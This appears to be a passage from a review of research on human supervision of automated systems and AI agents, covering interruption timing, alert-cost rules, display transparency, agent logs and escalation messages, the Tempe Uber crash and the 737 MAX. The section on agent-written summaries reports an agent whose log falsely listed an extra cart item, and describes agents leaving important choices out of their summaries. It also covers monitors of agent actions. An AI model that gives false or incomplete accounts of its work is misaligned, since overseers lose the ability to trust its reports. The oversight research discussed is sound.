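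The evidence that the arrows improved accuracy is fairly strong. The gain in speed was only 2.5 seconds, and it was significant only on a one-sided test, which doesn't check whether the arrows slowed people down. Students who stayed with the readings got no benefit, and some complained that the arrows distracted them. The researchers conclude that the arrows increased these students' workload, but the rise was only three points and they report no statistical test of it.

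Like the interrupted students, most operators under management by exception are doing something else when the alarm sounds. If a process can fail within 25 seconds of an alarm, even an operator who responds correctly may be too late. The students were beginners, which may have slowed them down, but they had been away for only two minutes. Someone who has not looked at the process for an hour would probably need longer.

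### Waiting for a break

Interruptions do less harm when they come between tasks. In a controlled experiment with 50 people doing ordinary computer tasks, Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, found that interruptions in the middle of a task slowed people down more and caused more errors, annoyance and anxiety than interruptions between tasks.

Smaller pauses within a task can also be good moments to interrupt. People see an activity as a series of steps, and *Oasis* (2010) calls the boundary between two steps a breakpoint. Breakpoints can be fine, medium or coarse. For a control room operator, a fine breakpoint might come after typing a new setting, and a coarse breakpoint after dealing with a whole incident. Holding notifications until a breakpoint shortens the resumption lag.

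To do this automatically, software has to recognise breakpoints as they occur. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) tested statistical models that detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes apart. Even so, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications waited for a breakpoint than when they arrived immediately. *A Framework for Intelligent Notification Management in Multitasking Domains* found that the disruption caused by an interruption varies with the size of the breakpoint, which is why telling the sizes apart matters.

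These studies used computer tasks, many of which don't change while the person looks away. An industrial process or a drone keeps going, so its operator may return to a different situation.

### Four ways to interrupt

McFarlane compared four methods of interrupting people during a task they could not pause. He illustrates them with the example of an operator steering a drone while eight software agents search for information that might affect its mission.

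| Method | With the drone operator | In the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | An agent interrupts at once and the operator must respond | The second task covered the game as soon as it arrived | Quickest answers, but the most wrong ones |
| Negotiated | An agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look | A brief flash, after which the player chose when to switch | Best game scores, but late answers and more tasks left undone |
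| Mediated | A go-between program decides when agents may interrupt | Tasks waited until the game was quiet or too many had built up | Game scores similar to immediate, with later answers |
| Scheduled | Agents report at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes | Tasks appeared every 25 seconds | Fewest switches, but the worst game scores and late answers |

In the experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. Each four-and-a-half-minute round had 80 interruptions, which were small puzzles about matching colours or shapes. The puzzles hid the game, which kept running behind them.

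McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is better where small delays in answering are critical. Seventeen of the players also liked negotiation best, although nine ranked it third or last. The players' ratings of their own ability to handle interruptions did not predict how well they did. But players tended to score best with the method they preferred, which is some reason to let operators choose.

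Scheduling probably did poorly largely because of the game. A 25-second schedule delivered about seven puzzles at a time, and a diplomat needed all three bounces within 14 seconds of jumping. An operator who can safely pause their work would lose much less by handling alerts in batches. The experiment also made every puzzle equally urgent. Real alerts vary in urgency, so an operator who can postpone them needs to know which ones cannot wait.

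### Weighing delay against interruption

In 1999, three Microsoft researchers proposed a rule for deciding this alert by alert. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, compare the cost of interrupting someone now with the cost of leaving them to find the message later. In its simplest form, the system should interrupt now if

C × t > K,

where C is the expected loss for each minute of delay, t is the number of minutes before the person would see the message anyway, and K is the expected cost of interrupting now.

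Suppose an operator checks for messages at every break, and the next break is 20 minutes away. Interrupting costs $20 if the operator is concentrating and $2 if not. From the operator's recent activity, the system estimates an 80 per cent chance that they are concentrating. The expected cost of interrupting now, K, is therefore 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $2 = $16.40.

Two alerts now arrive. The first is for a pump that has begun to vibrate. The pump has a 10 per cent chance of a failing bearing, which would cost $50 a minute, so C is $5 a minute. Waiting for the break would cost an expected $100, so the system should interrupt. The second is for a filter that needs changing this week. Delay costs 10 cents a minute, or $2 by the break, so this alert should wait.

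The answer also depends on how soon the break will come. If it were three minutes away, waiting would cost $15 even for the pump, slightly less than interrupting would.

Systems seldom know when the next break will come. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studied a policy called bounded deferral, in which the system waits for a break but interrupts anyway if none comes within a set time. Across 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees, the average period lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within two minutes. The researchers also calculated that, over one week, waiting up to four minutes would have cut the email alerts that reached one employee during busy periods from 20 to 4, and those that reached another from 80 to none.

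These figures come from activity logs, so they can't show whether the delays would have done any harm. The employees defined "busy" with their own rules, based on signs such as which program was open or whether someone was talking nearby. An operator in an emergency could stay busy for far longer than 43 seconds.

*Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achloptas and Horvitz) gives a rule for how long to wait. If the chance of a break is the same every minute, it is worth waiting another minute as long as the loss from waiting is smaller than that chance multiplied by K. In the example, K is $16.40, so with a 5 per cent chance of a break each minute the limit is 0.05 × $16.40, or 82 cents a minute. The loss from delaying the filter alert is below this limit, so that alert can wait as long as necessary, but the loss from delaying the pump alert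 is above it, so that one should go out at once.

A time limit on waiting is useful when delay does little harm at first and then suddenly does a lot. The refinery drum in the earlier example does no damage until it overflows. If it will overflow in 20 minutes and the operator needs 10 minutes to respond, the system can wait up to 10 minutes for a break in the operator's work, and then it has to interrupt.

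The system can also use the rule to decide when to combine alerts into a digest, a single message that covers several cases. Holding ten alerts like the one about the filter until the break would lose $20 in total. If reading a list of ten raised the cost of interrupting from $16.40 to $19, sending the list now would be slightly better than waiting, although none of the ten would justify an interruption alone. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel warn that adding up the values can exaggerate the benefit when several messages concern the same thing. The sum can also understate the benefit, because ten minor alerts from one machine may together point to a serious fault that none of them would suggest alone.

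Microsoft used these ideas in an email system called Priorities, which it introduced internally in 1998, according to its web page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. The hard part of applying them to a power plant or an AI agent is estimating C, because a system that can't diagnose a problem is unlikely to estimate accurately how fast the problem is getting worse.

### AI assistants that choose when to speak

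Recent experiments have tested timing with AI assistants that offer help or information unprompted. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues gave 18 programmers three versions of a coding assistant. One responded only to requests. Another also offered help at the boundaries between tasks. People understood its responses faster, but despite the timing, it disrupted their work and they found it hard to follow what it was doing. The third version reduced the disruption by adding a visible cursor for the AI and conversations attached to specific lines of code.

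For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five working days. Their assistant offered help 229 times. Developers took up 52 per cent of the offers that came just after they had committed their code (saved a finished piece of work to the project). They took up 31 per cent of the offers made because they had just rejected one of the assistant's edits, and dismissed 62 per cent.

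This fits the research on breakpoints, but the offers differed in more than timing. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but offered more help to developers who had just turned it down. Accepting an offer also doesn't show that the help was good, and only 27 per cent of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) varied the timing of a driverless car's messages but kept the wording the same. In the study, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a simulated car and watched the road or used a phone. On some rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On others, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds and did not mention three events. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance.

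Passengers found the selective voice much less interrupting, rating it 2.1 out of 7 compared with 3.7. Delayed messages seemed more appropriate than immediate ones, and the study found no significant loss of usefulness. But when the car stopped for a pedestrian without comment, the usefulness rating fell from 4.7 to 2.4, and some passengers said silence left them unsure whether the car had noticed an event. Operators face the same uncertainty when a system reports only exceptions. The passengers had no decisions to make, however, so the study measured their opinions and not how well they would have responded.

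Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the right moment. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that earlier tests of AI timing usually allow only one correct moment, often in an artificial conversation. Its own test, for AI agents in group chats, keeps the agent's contribution fixed and compares the timing with what participants wanted. That is a sensible standard for a chat, but an operator may not want to be interrupted even when a problem can't wait.

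### Now, at the next break, or in a digest

A designer can combine these findings into a rule for sorting alerts. The system first estimates how long each alert can wait, which is the time until serious harm minus the time the operator needs to understand the case and act. It then assesses whether anyone could undo the harm.

| Latest useful moment | Harm that someone can undo | Harm that nobody can undo |
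|---|---|---|
| Before the next break | Interrupt now if delay would cost more than the interruption; otherwise wait for the break | Interrupt now, unless the system can safely pause |
| After the next break but before the next digest | Wait for the break | Wait for the break, but interrupt if it doesn't come in time |
| After the next digest | Put it in the digest | Raise it separately at the next break |

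Pausing can make an alert less urgent. A coding agent that is about to delete a database can stop and ask, and waiting for a break in the operator's work only delays the agent's work, but a car in fast traffic can't safely stop and wait. The system also has to keep updating its estimates of urgency, because a problem that belonged in the digest this morning may need an immediate alert by the afternoon.

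Waiting for a break has the best experimental support, though mostly from studies of people doing computer tasks, not supervising autonomous systems. McFarlane's experiment supports interrupting immediately when a quick answer matters most. The evidence for limiting the wait comes from calculations and activity logs. Digests have less support, since the closest test is McFarlane's 25-second schedule, which did badly in a game that players couldn't pause. None of these experiments sorted alerts by whether the harm was reversible, so the part of the rule about reversibility is based only on reasoning.

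## How much detail should the operator see?

The operator has to judge each alert from what the display shows. Designs range from a display that stays blank while everything is normal to one that shows the whole process all the time.

### Dark displays and open ones

Airline pilots use the term "dark cockpit" for a display that stays blank when everything is normal. On an Airbus overhead panel, for example, the lights for fuel, hydraulics and electrical power stay off while each system is in its normal state. A pilot can check dozens of systems at a glance, because any light that is on is a reason to look more closely.

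A dark panel can mean several things. The systems may be healthy, a bulb or sensor may have failed, or a fault may have occurred that the designers provided no light for. Pilots can find broken bulbs with a switch that turns on every light, but no switch can test for a fault that nobody anticipated. A dark panel also doesn't show slow trends, such as a leak that the automation is still compensating for.

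A display that always shows the process lets the operator follow trends, notice problems that no alert covers, and stay familiar with normal behaviour. But someone has to keep reading it, and a change in one reading among a hundred is easy to overlook. Dekker and Woods recommend displays that form patterns an operator can scan quickly. For instance, engineers can mount a row of gauges so that every needle points straight up in normal running, which makes a single tilted needle obvious.

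Airliners combine the two approaches. They always show speed, altitude and the aircraft's angle to the horizon, because pilots use these to judge whether the aircraft is flying properly. The dark rule applies to the supporting systems.

Hiding what the automation is doing is riskier than hiding normal readings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as its example. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old airframe, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that pilots would never have to deal with MCAS, so the cockpit gave no sign when it was active and the crew's manual did not mention it. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS push two aircraft towards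 the ground while the pilots struggled against it, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Early in the design, Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS that would have come on only if the system failed, not whenever it was pushing the nose down.

Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars saves thousands of lives a year by correcting skids, and the driver doesn't have to understand it, decide anything or take over. Boeing's designers thought the same was true of MCAS, but pilots had to take over when a sensor failed. Automation can safely stay out of sight only if the operator will never have to correct it, and designers can easily be wrong about that.

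### Overview first, then details on demand

Details on demand is a compromise between dark and open displays. Its name comes from a motto that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave designers in 1996: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". Someone supervising 40 delivery drones might start with a map of all of them, zoom in on one district, and filter out every drone with a full battery. They could then click on one of the remaining drones to see its battery readings for the past hour.

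Offering details on request works only if operators look at them. Dekker and Woods compare the way effective supervisors search for information to a "directed telescope", the military historian Martin van Creveld's term for a commander's practice of sending trusted officers to look at any part of the army without waiting for the usual reports. If a system offers details only for cases it has flagged, an operator who is suspicious about another case cannot see its details.

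The refinery drum from the earlier examples shows how the layers work together. Suppose the alarm sounds at 14:00, 20 minutes before the drum will overflow, and starting a spare pump takes up to 10 minutes.

| Layer | What the operator sees | What it helps them decide |
|---|---|---|
| One line | Flare drum will overflow at 14:20. Start the spare pump or shut down the upstream unit by 14:10. | Whether to stop other work |
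| One screen | Liquid is entering at 3 cubic metres a minute and leaving at 1. The column's outlet valve reads "open", but nothing is flowing through it. The spare pump would remove another 3 a minute. Shutting down the upstream unit would stop the inflow but also halt production. If nobody responds by 14:12, the unit will shut down automatically. | What to do |
| Full record | Every level, flow, valve command and alarm for the past day, with times and maintenance notes | Whether the screen is right |

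An operator who reads only the first line can start the pump in time. The liquid in the drum will then fall by 1 cubic metre a minute, but the column will keep overflowing into it. The screen points to the real fault, because it shows the valve as open with no liquid flowing through it. The full record lets the operator check this, and might reveal that someone replaced the valve's position sensor last week.

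The contradiction about the valve has to appear on the screen as well as in the record, because people tend to open the deeper layers when something in the upper ones looks wrong. If the designer had left it out to keep the screen simple, the operator would have had little reason to open the record.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model is the best-known guide to choosing what to show when software makes its own plans. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published it in 2014. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness.

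- **Level 1** is what the system is doing: its goal, plan and current action. For example, it is sending drone 3 to search a harbour.
- **Level 2** is why. Drone 3 is the closest with a suitable camera, and a faster drone is low on fuel.
- **Level 3** is what the system expects to happen next, and how sure it is. Drone 3 should arrive in six minutes, but strong wind could delay it.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested three levels of detail with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each level. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

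Participants performed better as they saw more detail, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. They also trusted the software more, although Skraaning and colleagues point out that this held only for some parts of the data.

The result is encouraging, since reading an explanation usually takes time. But participants had a strong reason to read the explanations, because the software was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. They also received a proposal on every mission, which is closer to management by consent than by exception. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct decisions may read the next explanation less carefully.

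Skraaning and colleagues reviewed this and other tests of Chen's model and were not convinced. Performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but not consistently from one level to the next. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, which is a problem for a model built around it. Several of the studies, including Mercado and colleagues', did not report results for situation awareness. Researchers had also put different kinds of information at the same level, so their results are hard to compare.

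*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear control room crews in full-scale plant simulators. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed what small automatic devices were doing, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). In the third, automation carried out whole operating procedures and a dedicated display showed its activity, but the crews did not get the same benefit.

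One possible reason is that operators use a display for a single device to answer a narrow question, such as why a pump won't start. To follow an automated procedure, they have to keep track of many steps on an extra screen. But both the kind of automation and the way it was displayed differed from the first two experiments, so it isn't clear which mattered. According to Skraaning and colleagues, a 2009 simulator experiment showed that making automation visible can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

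The wider evidence is more favourable. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical fields and found a general trend towards better awareness and performance with greater transparency, though it varied with the task and the design. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret the display of an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of detail. More detail improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload.

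The design of the display may have helped. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, then refined the display in workshops with five. But the researchers gave the navigators in the experiment a display to interpret, whereas an operator on shore who supervises several ships would first have to notice that one of them needed attention.

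*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people who saw more of the automation's reasoning checked its advice less and decided faster. The paper presents this as a benefit, which it is when the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation of wrong advice may lead operators to skip the check that would have caught the mistake. On high-risk missions, participants checked more and were better at rejecting bad advice, but their workload was higher.

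More detail has therefore helped people most when it concerned a decision they were already facing. It seems to help less reliably when they have to follow a long series of automated steps, as supervisors of AI agents do.

### Logs that are too long to read

AI agents usually keep a log, or trace, of their actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its interface shows the plan, each action, screenshots, and summaries of groups of actions.

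In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the log repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

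The second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements along with the agent's assumptions. Participants could open annotated screenshots from any of the three, and the full log was always available.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments suggest another reason, since those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

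The display in the third study combined the checklist with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshots, much as Shneiderman recommended. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log.

| Measure | Ordinary log | Checklist linked to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
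| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seemed to save time but made little difference to accuracy, and participants who accepted wrong answers were more confident in them when using it. With only 12 participants, these figures are uncertain, and a moderate gain in accuracy is still possible. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefit. Even so, a display that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could be harmful if it leads them to check less.

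People may not use all the detail available to them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The code was always open in an editor, and participants could run their own tests or question the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

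Participants left the hidden defect in place in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They easily found defects when the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who didn't spent 5.8. They also spent more of that time without typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking.

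A visible failure may also briefly encourage people to look more closely at what comes next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator who has just seen the system fail is more likely to open the details than one who has just seen it succeed.

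*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. The studies discussed here did too, since researchers chose the tasks and participants had nothing to lose by approving bad work. A developer who knows the project and will have to maintain the code may check more carefully, or may have less time to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also used agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which much stronger models have since replaced. Current agents should make fewer such errors, but that could give people even less reason to open the log.

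### When the agent writes its own summary

Few operators have time to read a whole log, and many will rely on the agent's summary instead. The agent then controls most of what they learn.

The summary can be false. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. A better display doesn't help if the log behind it is false. In their third study, the checklist relied on the agent's account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it.

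A summary can also be accurate but leave out something important. Suppose an agent analysing a survey drops every incomplete response. If people on low incomes skipped more questions, the results will describe a richer group than the client asked about. The agent may treat the deletions as routine cleaning and not mention them. Even an agent that isn't trying to hide anything can't be relied on to report a choice it doesn't recognise as important.

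*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, so they also need to assess its actions while it works. A separate program could make this practical by looking for decisions the user should know about. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this and a set of tests for such programs.

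The method first uses an ordinary program, with no language model, to collect evidence from the agent's code or log and group each action with the request that led to it and the response that followed. Every piece of evidence keeps a link to its source. A language model then reads the organised evidence and picks out the decisions the user should check.

In one test, the researchers made 500 changes to the behaviour of working software. Each change contradicted the software's documentation but still passed its existing tests. Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor received only the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that caused it.

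Sun and colleagues tried eight language models as monitors. In most settings, the models were better at identifying important decisions and finding the evidence for them when they used the researchers' method than when they were given the original material. But on the real coding sessions, the highest score for identifying the decision was 0.52 out of 1, so a user who read only the monitor's findings would miss many decisions they would have wanted to question.

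The links to evidence may be more useful than the monitor's judgement. They let the user compare the agent's description of an action with its actual result, such as the contents of the shopping cart. But users have to open the links, and the coding study found that they often don't look more closely when nothing appears to be wrong.

### What an escalation message should contain

An escalation message has to make sense to someone who was doing something else when it arrived. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to remove inactive customer accounts, and the agent must get approval before deleting anything. The table lists what the agent's message might contain and how strong the evidence is for including each item.

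| Item | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and the deadline | Delete 4,000 inactive accounts? Answer needed by 17:00. | Standard practice for industrial alarms, but little direct testing |
| What happens if nobody answers | Nothing will be deleted. | Reasoning only |
| What has changed | Since the plan was approved, 312 of these accounts have turned out to have unpaid invoices. | Good: arrows marking changes made van der Kleij and colleagues' students more accurate after an interruption |
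| What the system has done, and why | It selected accounts with no login for two years. It has deleted none so far. | Mixed: helped with drone plans and small automatic devices, but not with automated nuclear procedures |
| The options and their likely results | Deletion is permanent. Leaving out the 312 accounts would take another 10 minutes. | Some support from Mercado and colleagues |
| Assumptions and gaps | It assumed that no login means no activity. It could not check use of the phone app. | Promising: the checklist did best in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, but on different tasks |
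| Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account | A link to the accounts in the customer database | The false shopping-cart entry shows the need; Sun and colleagues tested monitors, not users |
| A way to give another answer | Approve, refuse, leave out the 312, or write new instructions. | Users asked for this, but nobody tested whether it improved decisions |

The first line should state the decision, the deadline and what happens if the operator doesn't answer, because the operator needs these to decide whether to stop other work. The next screen should show the changes, options and assumptions. The reasons can be brief, since a long, plausible explanation may make the operator more confident without making them more accurate.

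In this example, the missing information about phone app use may matter most. Some of the 4,000 customers could be using the app every day without logging in to the website. An operator who sees only "Delete 4,000 inactive accounts?" would probably approve. But the more detailed message mentions the app only because the agent noticed that it couldn't check app use, and a less careful agent might have left that line out.

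The designer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software write part of the message. The software can count the accounts, check whether a backup exists and add the link to the database. It can also compare the list with recent payments and app use, and show any conflict on the first screen. The agent then has to supply only its reasons and assumptions, and the operator has some facts to check them against.

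## How do anomalies get missed, and how can the misses be found?

Either the system or its operator can miss an anomaly. The system may not recognise the problem at all, as when a Waymo car mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one. It may also detect signs of a problem but cross its alert threshold too late. Even when it raises the alert in time, the operator may not respond, perhaps because they are busy or have stopped trusting alerts after too many false ones.

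Each of these routes needs a different remedy. Lowering the alert threshold can make a late alert arrive sooner, but it doesn't help when the system hasn't recognised the problem, and it may make an operator who already ignores alerts respond even less. Investigators therefore need to know the exact order of events. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, left an unusually full record.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Experimental software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

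| Seconds before impact | What happened | Where the operator was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman. The software labelled her a vehicle, not in the car's path. | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The label kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. | Down |
| 1.5 | The software labelled her an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. | Down |
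| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second pause, without an alert. | Down, then up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the software planned to slow the car gradually. | At the road |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel. The car was doing 39 miles per hour. | At the road |

Uber's software tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

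Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause is a persistence delay, like those hospitals use to reduce alarms from bedside monitors. A delay of a few seconds may be harmless when a nurse has minutes to respond, but this one used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained. When it ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact.

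Without the pause, the alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, which was probably still too late for someone looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before impact. The threshold was therefore a problem apart from the pause, because the software did not treat the situation as an emergency until it predicted a collision.

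The changing labels were a sign that the software was having difficulty. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label began to switch back and forth, would have given the operator nearly two seconds to react. Dekker and Woods recommended this kind of early report of difficulty for air traffic control. But an alert for every label change might have sounded too often to be practical, depending on how often labels changed on ordinary drives.

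### Wrong, strong and silent

Uber's software produced signs of trouble, but sometimes a system has no indication that anything is wrong. Dekker and Woods describe this danger in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). They start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the actual world. Such a machine may do exactly what its model calls for and cause harm because the model is wrong. It is "strong" if it has the authority to act on its own, and "silent" if people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next.

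MCAS, the Boeing software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, fits all three words. It measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with a single sensor, so it could not check a false reading against another sensor. It could adjust the tail faster than the pilots could correct it with their electric switches, and it could start again five seconds after each adjustment. Boeing had an alert for when the aircraft's angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

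The same thing could happen with an AI agent. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out a test database, but a wrong setting has connected it to the live one. Deleting records from a test database is routine, so the agent rates the risk at 0.01 per cent. Lowering the alert threshold from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent would still not trigger an alert. The agent deletes the records and reports that the job went well. A check would need information from outside the agent's model, such as the address of the server it is connected to, to catch the mistake.

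In a talk on AI agents, Woods (2025) warned that more capable agents will cause more harm when they misbehave. Dekker and Woods argue that similar failures keep occurring in fields as different as share trading and drug infusion, so designers should test for them as a standard type of failure. They are answering a common objection that each accident has its own engineering fix, such as a second sensor for MCAS. Their advice is reasonable, but a collection of accidents can't show how common such failures are.

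Designers can't rely on the alarm system alone to catch anomalies, because it can fail silently too. Bainbridge asked in 1983 who would notice if it did, and the usual answer is a person watching in the background.

### Why a person watching in the background is a weak safeguard

Uber told its operators to watch the road and keep their hands just above the steering wheel. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a video, and for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it.

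The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber had not done enough to counter complacency. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Five months before the crash, it began sending out one operator per car instead of two.

People lose concentration even when they are trying to pay attention. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem in the 1940s using a task that resembled watching a radar screen. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

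Reliable automation gives people another reason to stop checking. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while software monitored four gauges for them. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every 10-minute period. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted.

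For one group, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, 14 of every 16 for half the people and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For a second group, the rate switched between these two every 10 minutes. The groups did about equally well at first. From the second period onwards, the group with changing reliability noticed significantly more of the malfunctions that the software had missed. After the fourth period, that group caught more than 80 per cent of them, while the other group's rate stayed low.

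In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped catching any malfunctions. The group whose software had been steady in its reliability improved but never caught up. It made no significant difference whether the steady software had caught 14 malfunctions or only 9. The researchers think people form an early opinion of the automation and don't revise it while its performance stays the same.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with a total of 40 people. The gap in failure detection between steady and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was steady.

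"Complacency" is a somewhat unfair word for how the 1992 participants behaved, because they had been told to focus on the joystick and the fuel and so had good reason to look at the gauges less. The experiments are a poor guide to highly reliable systems, because even the better software missed 12 malfunctions an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the effect could still matter at 99 per cent reliability or more, but did not test this.

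### Rare problems are harder to see

People can also miss a rare problem while looking for it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. They therefore also raise fewer false alarms.

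Fleck and Mitroff challenged this finding in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). They thought people who had answered "no" dozens of times in a row often pressed the key too quickly and knew at once that they had made a mistake. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these errors. If this were the whole explanation, an undo button would largely solve the problem.

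A hospital experiment suggests that specialists miss more anomalies when anomalies are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without cancer to a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When specialists viewed the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. A hasty key press is unlikely to explain a mistake in a medical report, but this is only one study, and its researchers urged caution.

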